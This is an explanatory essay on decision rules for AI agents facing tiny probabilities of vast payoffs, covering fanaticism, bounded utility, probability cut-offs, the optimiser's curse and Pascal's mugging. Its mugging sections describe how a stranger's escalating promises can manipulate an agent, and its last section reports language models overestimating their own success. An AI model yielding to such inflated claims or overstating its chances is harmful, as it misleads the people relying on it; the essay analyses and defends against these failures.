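Comparing problems by expected value works well when the chances of success are a few per cent. But it also lets a large enough prize make up for any chance, however small. A designer has to decide whether the agent should accept such trades and, if not, what rule should prevent it from doing so.

### Fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for sure.

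If value has no upper limit, an agent that maximises expected value will give up a certain gain v for a tiny chance ε of a large enough prize V. The gamble has an expected value of εV, so it beats v whenever V is greater than v/ε, and without an upper limit some prize is always that large. If v is $1 million and ε is 1 in a trillion, any prize above $10^18 is enough.

Wilkinson's main example is a donor who can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One distributes bednets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. A donor who maximises expected value would fund the research even if its chance of success were 1 in 10^100, and even if the bednets saved a billion people.

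Fanaticism is the view that, however small the chance of winning, some prize would be large enough to justify the gamble. A fanatical agent can still reject a long shot if the prize is too small. For example, it would refuse, as anyone else would, to pay $300 for a 1 in a trillion chance of $500,000.

### Fifty thousand swaps

Fanaticism is hard to reject, even though most people find it absurd. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade, so the person accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering swaps that each multiply the prize by ten and lower its probability by 0.1%.

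| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1 in 2 |
| 6,904 | 10^6,904 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 27,617 | 10^27,617 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 swaps, the person will almost certainly die that night. Each swap looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the one from God.

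Beckstead and Thomas show that any rule for ranking gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- It is reckless. For any sure payoff and any positive probability, there is some finite payoff such that the gamble is better. This is nearly the same condition as fanaticism.
- It is timid. Some slight drop in the probability of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size, no matter how strictly we define "slight".
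- It violates transitivity. It ranks A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

The derivation starts with any sure payoff. If the rule is not timid, we can lower the probability slightly and raise the payoff enough to get a better gamble, then do the same to the new gamble. A finite number of these steps takes the probability from 1 down to any positive number. If the rule is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the rule is reckless.

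Giving up transitivity is a poor choice for an AI agent. An agent that prefers each ticket to the one before, but prefers God's ticket to the last one, would pay a small fee for each of the 50,000 swaps and another to get God's ticket back. It would also have no utility function, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes transitive preferences.

Timidity has odd results even when no probability is tiny, although it sounds like ordinary caution. Beckstead and Thomas compare a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 9.9% chance of saving some vast number. Someone following a timid rule might prefer the 10% chance. Now suppose that a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win activates a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000, except that 1% of the time it will malfunction and save only 999. This is clearly an improvement. Each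 further upgrade multiplies the usual number saved by ten and reduces the number saved in that 1% of cases by one. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine saves nobody when it malfunctions, so the ticket gives a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. Anyone who still prefers the original 10% chance must think that at least one of the upgrades was a mistake.

### Unbounded expected value

A designer can accept recklessness and have the agent maximise expected value with no upper limit. Each of the devil's swaps multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so this agent accepts all 50,000.

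Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that its rivals are worse. An agent that rejects it must decline attractive trades like the devil's. Its ranking of options may also depend on tiny differences in probability. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper points out that a decision maker would then sometimes need arbitrarily precise probability estimates. The agent's choices can depend on events it cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. It may also refuse to rank two options the way it knows it would rank them if it learned more.

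He also argues that we should put little trust in our intuitions about small probabilities. He cites findings that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This weakens the intuition against fanaticism but gives no positive reason to be a fanatic. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views, and that the others raise problems for fanatics too.

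The St Petersburg game shows one such problem. A fair coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the expected value is infinite. When the prizes are money, a limit on the bank's funds removes most of the paradox. If the bank can pay at most 2^40 dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, the expected value is only $41. But this answer doesn't work if the prizes are units of value and value has no limit.

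The game is then worth more than any prize it can give, so an agent that has just won would hand back its winnings, however large, for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless rule has this problem, including rules that do not use expected value. For any payoff x₀, recklessness guarantees a payoff x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than a sure x₀, then a payoff x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than a sure x₁, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances together is at least as good as any one of them alone, so it is better than every payoff it can give.

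Infinite prizes cause even more trouble. If a reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff to a sure thing, it must also prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff, since that is better still. Any chance of an infinite payoff therefore beats any finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could either build a utopia or look for a way to create infinite value, which is in fact impossible. If its members were obsessed with infinity, they would probably put nearly all their resources into the search. Each failure would make them more certain that it was hopeless, but never completely certain, so they would never stop. An AI research agent with the same decision rule could also keep searching for something impossible.

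Another common defence of maximising expected value is that it does best in the long run. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this depends on which gambles the agent faces. An agent that makes 149 independent attempts at 2% each will probably succeed at least once. One that makes a million attempts at 1 in a trillion each still has only about a 1 in a million chance of succeeding at all, so maximising expected value will almost certainly leave it worse off.

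### Bounded utility

The designer could instead give the agent's utility function a ceiling. Suppose a gain of x dollars has a utility of x/(x + 10 million). A gain of $10 million then has a utility of 0.5, a gain of $90 million has 0.9, and no gain reaches 1. (The exponential function behind constant absolute risk aversion also has a ceiling.)

For small amounts this function is almost a straight line, so the agent treats ordinary gambles much as an expected-value maximiser would. It values the 2% attempt the same as a sure $9,200, slightly below the attempt's expected value of $9,700. But it won't spend $300 on a chance below about 1 in 33,000, however large the prize, because losing $300 lowers its utility by 0.00003 and even an infinite prize raises it by only 1. Choosing the ceiling therefore also sets the smallest chance the agent will pay for at each price.

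The best argument for a ceiling on utility is that, as Kosonen notes, the standard assumptions of expected utility theory require one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as an option in between. If the better option is a St Petersburg game with infinite expected utility, any chance of playing it makes the mixture better than the option in between, so no mixture is exactly as good.

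A bounded agent is timid, and its timidity can start very early. If its utility for x years of life is x/(x + 100), it accepts five of the devil's swaps and then stops, with a 99.5% chance of living another 100,000 years. It refuses a million years because they would add less utility than the extra 0.1% risk takes away. Near the ceiling, it is almost indifferent to further gains. In Beckstead and Thomas' example, one gamble gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. A bounded agent can prefer the first because of that extra second.

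The ceiling can also make the agent's choices depend on events it cannot affect. Suppose the dollar function above applies to the total value of all mathematical research, and the agent learns that a distant laboratory has already produced results worth $990 million. The agent is now much closer to the ceiling, where another $300 hardly matters, so it will spend $300 on chances as small as 1 in 3.3 million if the prize is large enough. This limit is 100 times lower than it was before the news. The designer can avoid this dependence on outside events by counting only the value that the agent itself adds, but must then decide whether to restart the count at each attempt, each project or each year.

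A ceiling on value can make some long shots more attractive. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A bounded agent may therefore prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the past was horrible. Similarly, an agent that values only a solution, and is 99.9999% sure that it has found a correct proof, will still spend any sum to remove the remaining doubt. The ceiling limits how much an agent will spend on a prize only if the agent also counts its spending as a loss.

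A ceiling on utility is also easy to remove by accident. Suppose an agent is unsure which of several utility functions describes what its user wants, so it maximises a weighted average of them. If any function with a weight above zero has no ceiling, the average has none either. Beckstead and Thomas use this result to argue that, on a popular approach to moral uncertainty, anybody who gives a reckless theory any credence must be reckless. Kosonen shows that bounded utility, combined with the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in people's lives, sometimes recommends a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some.

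### Probability cut-offs

A probability cut-off treats chances below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested such a rule in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of it in 2019. A cut-off is attractive mainly because it excludes tiny chances without changing how the agent values large prizes or handles ordinary risks.

The simplest version ignores every outcome with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas consider it fatally flawed because the result depends on how we group outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a problem will try if "a solution" counts as one outcome. But that 2% might be spread across 50,000 possible proofs, each with a chance of 1 in 2.5 million. If each proof counts as a separate outcome, the agent ignores all of them and concludes that it cannot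 succeed.

Beckstead and Thomas fix this with what they call tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, up to the threshold, except to break ties. The result doesn't depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. For middling probabilities, tail discounting mostly agrees with expected value.

Ignoring chances below a cut-off gives strange results near the threshold. If the cut-off is 1 in a million, a chance just below it of saving 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of saving one. Nobody can estimate probabilities accurately enough to apply this distinction. The rule also gives less protection than it seems to, because it permits recklessness at any probability above the threshold. An agent with this cut-off accepts about 13,800 of the devil's swaps and ends with a chance of survival barely above 1 in a million.

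Tail discounting still gives full weight to small changes in a larger chance. If a project already has a 30% chance of success, an action that raises this by 1 in a trillion gets its full expected value, so a large enough prize could justify spending any amount on that action. AI agents often face this kind of choice, since one more check or a slightly longer search usually adds a little to an already substantial chance.

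A cut-off can also make an agent pay for something it could have had for free. Suppose someone will toss a coin, and if it lands heads, the agent will choose between $300 and a lottery with a 1.5 in a million chance of $1 billion. After heads, the lottery's chance is above the cut-off, so the agent would choose it. Before the toss, the overall chance of winning is only 0.75 in a million, so the agent counts it as zero and would prefer to take the $300. It therefore pays $1 in advance to have the lottery removed, although it could have waited and chosen the $300 itself.

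Philosophers call such a sequence of choices a money pump. This one works because mixing two gambles with the same third gamble (here, nothing on tails) can reverse a cut-off agent's preference between them. Such a reversal violates the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions. Kosonen considers this money pump a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

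The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that separates an agent's caution from how much it values each outcome. The agent has a utility function and a risk function r, which transforms probabilities. The risk function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and for a cautious agent, r(p) is less than p for every probability p in between. A chance p of a prize with utility u, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) × u.

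If r(p) = p² and utility equals dollars, a 2% chance counts as 0.04%. The attempt in the running example is then worth 0.0004 × $500,000 − $300 = −$100, so the agent refuses it. It would accept if the chance of success were above about 2.45%.

The theory is appealing because it lets an agent be cautious about gambles without treating its second million dollars as worth less than its first. But it doesn't prevent fanaticism, because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, r(p) × u can still be as large as we like if utility has no ceiling. An agent with r(p) = p² accepts all 50,000 of the devil's swaps, because each one multiplies the value of its ticket by about 9.98. When the chance of winning is 1 in a trillion, it pays $300 if the prize is above $3 × 10^26.

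The agent's answer also depends on whether it evaluates attempts one at a time or together. If it evaluates 16 problems separately, each with a 2% chance of success, it refuses them all. But if it evaluates all 16 as one project, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, it values the project at about $34,000, because squaring the 28% chance of at least one solution reduces it much less than squaring 2%. Anyone who uses this rule has to specify how much of the work the agent should evaluate at once.

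### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Few people dispute that a rational agent must never choose a dominated option. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that the agent may otherwise choose as it likes.

On its own, this settles very little. The agent is certain to finish with at least $0 if it makes no attempt, but has only a 2% chance of doing so if it tries. Only trying can bring it $499,700, however, so neither option dominates the other.

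The result changes if the agent is uncertain about what it will have anyway. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty and assumes that it is independent of what the agent chooses. Suppose the laboratory that runs the agent has other income, which misses its forecast by $1 million on average. Paying $300 makes the laboratory miss a given target for its total income only if its other income would have cleared that target by less than $300. A solution makes it reach the target if its other income would have fallen short by up to $499,700. The other income is so much more likely to land in this wider range that even a 2% chance of a solution more than makes up for the fee. This is true for every target, so the attempt dominates.

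For a simple kind of background we can calculate exactly when this happens. Suppose the other income follows a double exponential distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak, and misses its forecast by b on average. An attempt that costs c and has a chance p of a prize V dominates doing nothing when

p ≥ (1 − e^(−c/b)) / (1 − e^(−V/b)).

With b at $1 million, the attempt in the running example dominates if its chance of success is at least 0.076%, close to the 0.06% that expected value requires. Even an unlimited prize lowers the required chance only to 0.03%. If b is very large compared with the prize, the required chance is c/V, the same as for expected value. If the prize is very large compared with b, the required chance is about c/b, and making the prize larger has no further effect. This illustrates Tarsney's two main results, that enough background uncertainty makes the option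 with the higher expected value dominant, and that this is harder when the option's advantage depends on a minute chance of an enormous payoff.

The rule therefore follows expected value in ordinary cases and leaves the agent free to decline extreme long shots. Its worst drawback is that the agent's obligations depend on its uncertainty about things it cannot affect, much as they do under a utility ceiling. An agent that cares only about its own project has no background uncertainty, so the rule gives it very little guidance. An agent that counts all the value in the world has so much background uncertainty that the rule may require it to take some very long shots. The designer also needs another rule for cases where no option dominates. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) defends a similar middle position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks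 but rules out the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

### Building a rule into an artificial agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed an agent that applies a cut-off to its whole policy, meaning its complete plan for every situation it might meet. For each policy, the agent calculates the probability of each level of utility. It treats the most extreme results, up to the cut-off, as no better or worse than the results next to them. It then picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

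With a cut-off of 1 in a million, this agent ignores a single 1 in 10 million chance. But if it expects 1,000 such independent chances, a policy of taking all of them has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least one success, so the agent takes it into account. This is sensible for risks that recur, such as engine failures across a fleet of aircraft. The agent also avoids the coin-toss money pump, because it plans from the start to take the $300 and keeps to its plan. But it must then take the $300 even after the coin lands heads, when an agent choosing afresh would prefer the lottery. It also has to predict every gamble it will face, and a longer working life can raise the combined chance above the cut-off when a shorter one would not.

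A fanatical agent would have to give way to anybody who promised it enough, as in Pascal's mugging. If Wilkinson is right that fanaticism is rational, that holds for artificial agents too, and a computer can multiply by 1 in a trillion without the errors that people make. But the result is useless if the 1 in a trillion is a guess. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our resistance to reckless choices may partly reflect reasonable worries about bad evidence and trickery, which arise in real cases but are excluded from their idealised ones.

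A designer can therefore use a cut-off as a safety measure without believing that ideally rational agents would have one. The philosophical objections then become engineering problems. The designer can define "a solution that the verifier accepts" as a single outcome, set the cut-off well below any chance that matters for the agent's real work, and prevent strangers from offering the agent side bets. The cut-off will still be arbitrary, and the agent will behave oddly near it.

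### The rules in the running example

The table shows what each rule does when an attempt costs $300. The 2% column uses the usual prize of $500,000, and the other column sets no limit on the claimed prize.

| Rule | 2% chance of $500,000 | 1 in a trillion chance of any prize |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded expected value | Tries | Tries if the prize is above $300 trillion |
| Bounded utility, half its ceiling at $10 million | Tries | Never tries |
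| Cut-off at 1 in a million | Tries | Never tries |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Refuses | Tries if the prize is above $3 × 10^26 |
| Stochastic dominance, background of $1 million | Must try | Must refuse below about $19.5 million, may do either above that |
| Armstrong's agent, cut-off at 1 in a million | Tries | Tries only if its policy includes about a million such chances or more, and the prize is large enough |

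At 2%, only the risk-weighted agent refuses, and it would accept with a slightly less cautious risk function. With r(p) = p^1.5, for example, it values the attempt at about $1,100. At 1 in a trillion, the rules give different answers only because the prize can grow. If the prize stays at $500,000, every agent in the table refuses.

A designer can therefore avoid most of this dispute by fixing the value of the goal in advance. For an open problem with a stated prize, expected value is a reasonable rule, and the agent will not chase absurdly small chances. The choice of rule matters much more if the agent can revise the value of its goal or accept someone else's claim about it. The designer should then at least cap the value the agent may assign to any result and make sure the agent still accounts for the resources it uses.

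## Estimating the chance of success

Once the designer has fixed the value of the goal, the agent's choices depend mostly on its estimate of the chance of success. Suppose a solution is worth $1 billion and an attempt costs $300. The attempt has an expected value of $700 if the chance of success is 1 in a million, and almost $1 million if the chance is 1 in a thousand. An agent that mistakes the first chance for the second overstates the value of trying by a factor of about 1,400.

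Estimating the chance of success accurately often matters more than the choice of decision rule. The rules in the previous section mostly agree once the prize is fixed, and a bad enough estimate gives the wrong answer under any of them. Errors in the estimates also don't cancel out, because the agent uses the estimates to choose between plans.

### The optimiser's curse

An agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Every estimate contains some error, and a plan is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is upward.

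Suppose an agent thinks of 1,000 plans for solving an open problem, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The agent's estimate for each plan is the true chance multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two thirds of the estimates then lie between 0.04% and 0.27%, which is fairly accurate for such a hard question. But the largest of 1,000 such factors is typically about 25, so the plan with the highest estimate appears to have about a 2.5% chance. With the prize and cost of the running example, the agent expects to gain $12,200 from this plan, when its true expected value is $200.

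Part of the exaggeration arises because these noise factors average about 1.65 instead of 1. Dividing every estimate by 1.65 makes the estimates right on average, but the plan with the highest estimate still looks about 15 times better than it is. The problem also grows with the number of plans. With the original noise, the plan with the highest estimate looks about 4.5 times better than it is when there are ten plans, and about 125 times better when there are a million. AI agents are especially prone to this error because they can generate many plans with very little effort.

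All the plans in this example are equally good, so choosing among them does no harm. But an agent that acts on the estimate would pay up to $12,500 for an attempt worth only $500.

When some options are better than others, the curse is weaker but still substantial. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give results for a choice between three options. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

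The curse also biases the agent towards the plans it understands least. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 30 charities, half "grounded" and half "speculative". The two kinds were equally good on average, but the estimates for speculative charities had errors four times as large. Picking the charity with the highest estimate led to a speculative one 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. A research agent faces the same problem when it compares a familiar technique with an unfamiliar one.

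### Shrinking the estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimate as a piece of evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the agent would expect of a typical plan before studying this one. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, with α = 1/(1 + σ²/τ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and τ is the standard deviation of the true values. In titotal's simulation, τ is 100 lives and the prior mean is 0. For the grounded charities, σ is 50, so α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For the speculative ones, σ is 200, so α is 0.2 and the same estimate becomes 50.

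Errors in estimates of small probabilities tend to be multiplicative, so it makes sense to apply the formula to the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose the true chances of the 1,000 plans differ a little, with τ equal to 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, and σ is still 1. Then α is 0.2. An estimate of 2.5% is 25 times the typical 0.1%, and the correction reduces this factor to 25^0.2, or about 1.9. The corrected chance is about 0.2%, and the expected value of the attempt drops from $12,200 to about $700.

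This correction can change the order of the estimates only if some are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 20 coins in either direction, and the highest is 60. All nine of these boxes contain 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice.

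Finding values for σ and τ is hard because, as titotal points out, an evaluator sees only the estimates and cannot easily separate real differences from errors. Estimates may also share the same errors, which weakens the curse, and a poor correction can add new ones. The charity evaluator GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the curse, but it multiplies one study's estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. Corrections are easier to check when there are many similar estimates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its method reduced bias more than existing ones in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

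For open mathematical problems, a record of failures like Epoch AI's can supply the prior. Given Astra's 3% success rate on the Erdős problems, an agent that gives itself a 40% chance on a similar problem should have a good reason. But that 3% is an average over a few problems that Astra could solve reliably and many that it never solved. Shrinking every estimate towards 3% would make the estimates far too low for the easy problems and too high for most of the others. Evidence about which kind of problem the agent faces, such as progress on a key lemma, is more useful than a precise value of α.

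### When the argument may be wrong

People usually arrive at a very small probability through an argument, such as a calculation based on a physical model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result is only the probability of the event if the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

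Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The chance of forty heads in a row is about 1 in a trillion only if the coin is fair. If 1 in 10 million coins has two heads, the chance with an unfamiliar coin is about 1 in 10 million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a more serious example, a talk in which a physicist put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10^-40. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small by itself.

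Ord and colleagues suggest looking for errors in the theory, the model and the calculations separately. If each has a 99% chance of being adequate, given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 97% chance of being sound. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. Retractions miss many errors, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Smith and Winkler's simulation shows that calculations often fail too. A second, independent argument helps a lot. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

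Ord and colleagues write about catastrophes, where underestimating a tiny chance is dangerous. For a long-shot goal, an overlooked flaw often makes success less likely. If an agent estimates a 2% chance of success but has a 30% chance of having missed a fatal obstacle, the true chance is 1.4%. When the estimate is 1 in a trillion, allowing for error will usually raise it. This is a poor reason to try the plan, because the extra probability comes from ways of succeeding that nobody has described, and plans that need fewer resources may deserve the same allowance.

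### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is an attack that exploits the weakness of small probability estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007, and Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in a short dialogue in 2009. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) retells and continues Bostrom's version.

A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and claims he can use magic to grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10^16 chance that the stranger is telling the truth. He values the wallet as much as one extra day of life, and he values each further day equally. The stranger therefore offers him 10^18 days. The offer has an expected value of 100 days and the wallet is worth one, so Pascal hands it over.

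The trick works because Pascal commits to a probability before the mugger chooses the prize. If Pascal had said 1 in 10^50, the mugger could have offered 10^52 days. Bounded utility or a probability cut-off would stop this, but with the drawbacks described earlier. The defences below try to stop it by changing the agent's estimates instead, so the agent can still maximise unbounded expected value.

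Yudkowsky was interested in artificial agents that assign higher prior probabilities to simpler hypotheses. This is a reasonable principle in science, but it offers little protection from a mugger who promises a huge prize. Writing 10^1000 instead of 10^100 takes one more digit, which makes the mugger's claim only slightly more complicated but the prize 10^900 times larger. The probability that the agent assigns to the claim therefore falls much more slowly than the prize grows.

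### Priors that fall as the stakes rise

An obvious response is to give larger promises lower probabilities. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that the chance of anyone being able to change an agent's utility by U should fall at least as fast as 1/U. A promise ten times larger is then at least ten times less likely to be true, so the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer.

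The commenter's main reason is that expected utility would otherwise have no finite value. But for it to be finite, the probability has to fall somewhat faster than 1/U. If it falls exactly as fast, possible prizes of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on each add the same amount to the total, as in the St Petersburg game, and the sum is still infinite. It is also odd to choose beliefs because they make the calculations work, since those beliefs may be false.

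The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason. Suppose a stranger says that your decision will affect 10^30 people. Very few of those people can be able to decide the fate of all the others, so you should start with odds of about 1 in 10^30 that you are one of them. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. It grows in proportion to the number of people affected, so it cancels out the larger stakes.

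For realistic goals, the penalty does little harm. A chemist who seems to have a drug that could help 10 million patients starts with odds of 1 in 10 million, but laboratory records and trial results can overcome that. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that hardly any evidence could overcome the penalty when the stakes are enormous. If the mugger rearranged the stars to prove his powers, the agent would have to consider whether its sensors were faulty. That is far more likely than 1 in 10^30, so the agent would still not believe him, and it could never learn that it really could help 10^30 people.

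Hanson's reasoning also depends on counting people. Pascal's mugger offers one man a very long life, so the penalty does not apply unless we also count moments of life. The penalty does not obviously apply to a prize in dollars.

A simpler reason for suspicion is that a liar can promise any amount, while an honest person can promise only what they can deliver. Larger offers are therefore more likely to be lies. This justifies lowering the probability that an offer is honest as the offer grows, but that probability may not fall fast enough to offset the larger prize.

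### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should combine even unbiased expected-value estimates with a prior instead of taking them literally. The more uncertain an estimate is, the less weight he would give it. Smith and Winkler's correction uses the same arithmetic.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a claim is as large as the claim. A claim of size X then has a corrected value of X/(1 + X²), which falls as X rises above 1. A mugger's promise of 1 is worth 0.5, a promise of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a promise of 1,000 is worth about 0.001.

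This result depends on the normal prior, under which enormous values are practically impossible before anyone makes a claim. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a value above 100 is less than 1 in 10^2,000. If a few opportunities are thousands of times better than the rest, a prior that allows for them produces a much weaker correction. The adjustment also doesn't change the estimates for gambles with well-established odds. That is reasonable, but it means an agent with unbounded utility would still accept a tiny but known chance of a large enough prize.

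### Planning for one's own mistakes

In his dialogue, Russell considers whether Pascal can protect himself by deciding in advance how to respond to muggers. Pascal's friend Arnauld points out that Pascal may misjudge the muggers' honesty, and that a plan made in advance can allow for this.

In the simplest example, half the muggers Pascal might meet have a 10^-16 chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10^-20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random, so the average chance is about 5 × 10^-17 whatever he guesses. The mugger asks for his estimate, then offers a return that, by that estimate, is worth 50% more than what Pascal would give up, which is worth one day. If Pascal guesses the higher chance, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. The expected value of that offer is only 0.75 of a day, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower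 chance, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10^20 days, which has an expected value of about 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept. Pascal therefore turns away muggers who look relatively honest to him and pays those who look dishonest.

Pascal objects that he should ignore guesses that carry no information. Arnauld replies that real guesses carry some information, and that Pascal can also misjudge how much.

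Russell then considers a more realistic case, where estimates are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. Such errors inflate expected values, because the average of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 is well above 10^-15. In the dialogue's example, the true probabilities are centred on 10^-16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three orders. Arnauld says Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225.

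That figure doesn't follow from these assumptions. The median corrected probability is about 1.7 × 10^-15, much lower than the estimate. But expected value depends on the mean, which is about 2.6 × 10^-12, slightly higher than the estimate. The remaining uncertainty is so wide that a few relatively large probabilities dominate the average. An agent can therefore shrink its estimates in the standard way and still be as vulnerable to Pascal's mugging as before.

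Russell's main conclusion holds despite this problem, because any such discount is finite and a large enough prize can overcome it. Planning ahead can still help in practice. For example, the designer can decide that the agent will never act on a stranger's unsupported promise. But such a rule protects the agent by restricting its actions, and depends little on the agent's estimates.

### Muggers and honest long shots

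A designer who wants an agent to refuse muggers must avoid making it refuse research as well. Kaczmarek's unpublished manuscript *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers, each of which costs pocket change. In one, a stranger promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the other, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, but many people would refuse the first and accept the second.

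Kaczmarek's explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits our best understanding of how the world works, while the magic would force us to abandon that understanding. He proposes that an agent may ignore outcomes that are possible only under theories it hardly believes. The agent can then pursue ordinary long shots, however unlikely, while ignoring magic. The proposal still needs a threshold for how weakly the agent must believe a theory before ignoring it, so it keeps some of the problems of a probability cut-off. It could also lead the agent to ignore the possibility of a scientific discovery that overturns accepted theory. Kaczmarek admits that the proposal doesn't protect against ordinary lies, since the warlord may never release the medicine.

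The source of the numbers also matters. In the running example, the laboratory fixes the value of a solution before the agent estimates its chances, past attempts on similar problems provide evidence for the estimate, and nobody gains by persuading the agent to try. In Pascal's mugging, the mugger chooses the prize after hearing the probability, profits if the agent accepts, and offers no mechanism or track record. A designer can check for a mugging by asking whether the claimed chance would stay the same if the prize were a thousand times smaller. If the argument for trying works only because somebody can keep increasing the prize, the agent should reject it.

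The same mistake can happen without a mugger. An agent that invents its own goals and estimates their value and chance of success may choose the goal it has overestimated most, because of the optimiser's curse. This is another reason for someone else to set the goal's value.

### Whether current models can predict their own success

An agent with a long-shot goal often has to estimate its own chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this ability in three experiments with Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

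Barkan and colleagues asked language models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying it. The prompt warned that failure after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that they couldn't solve a task before giving an estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

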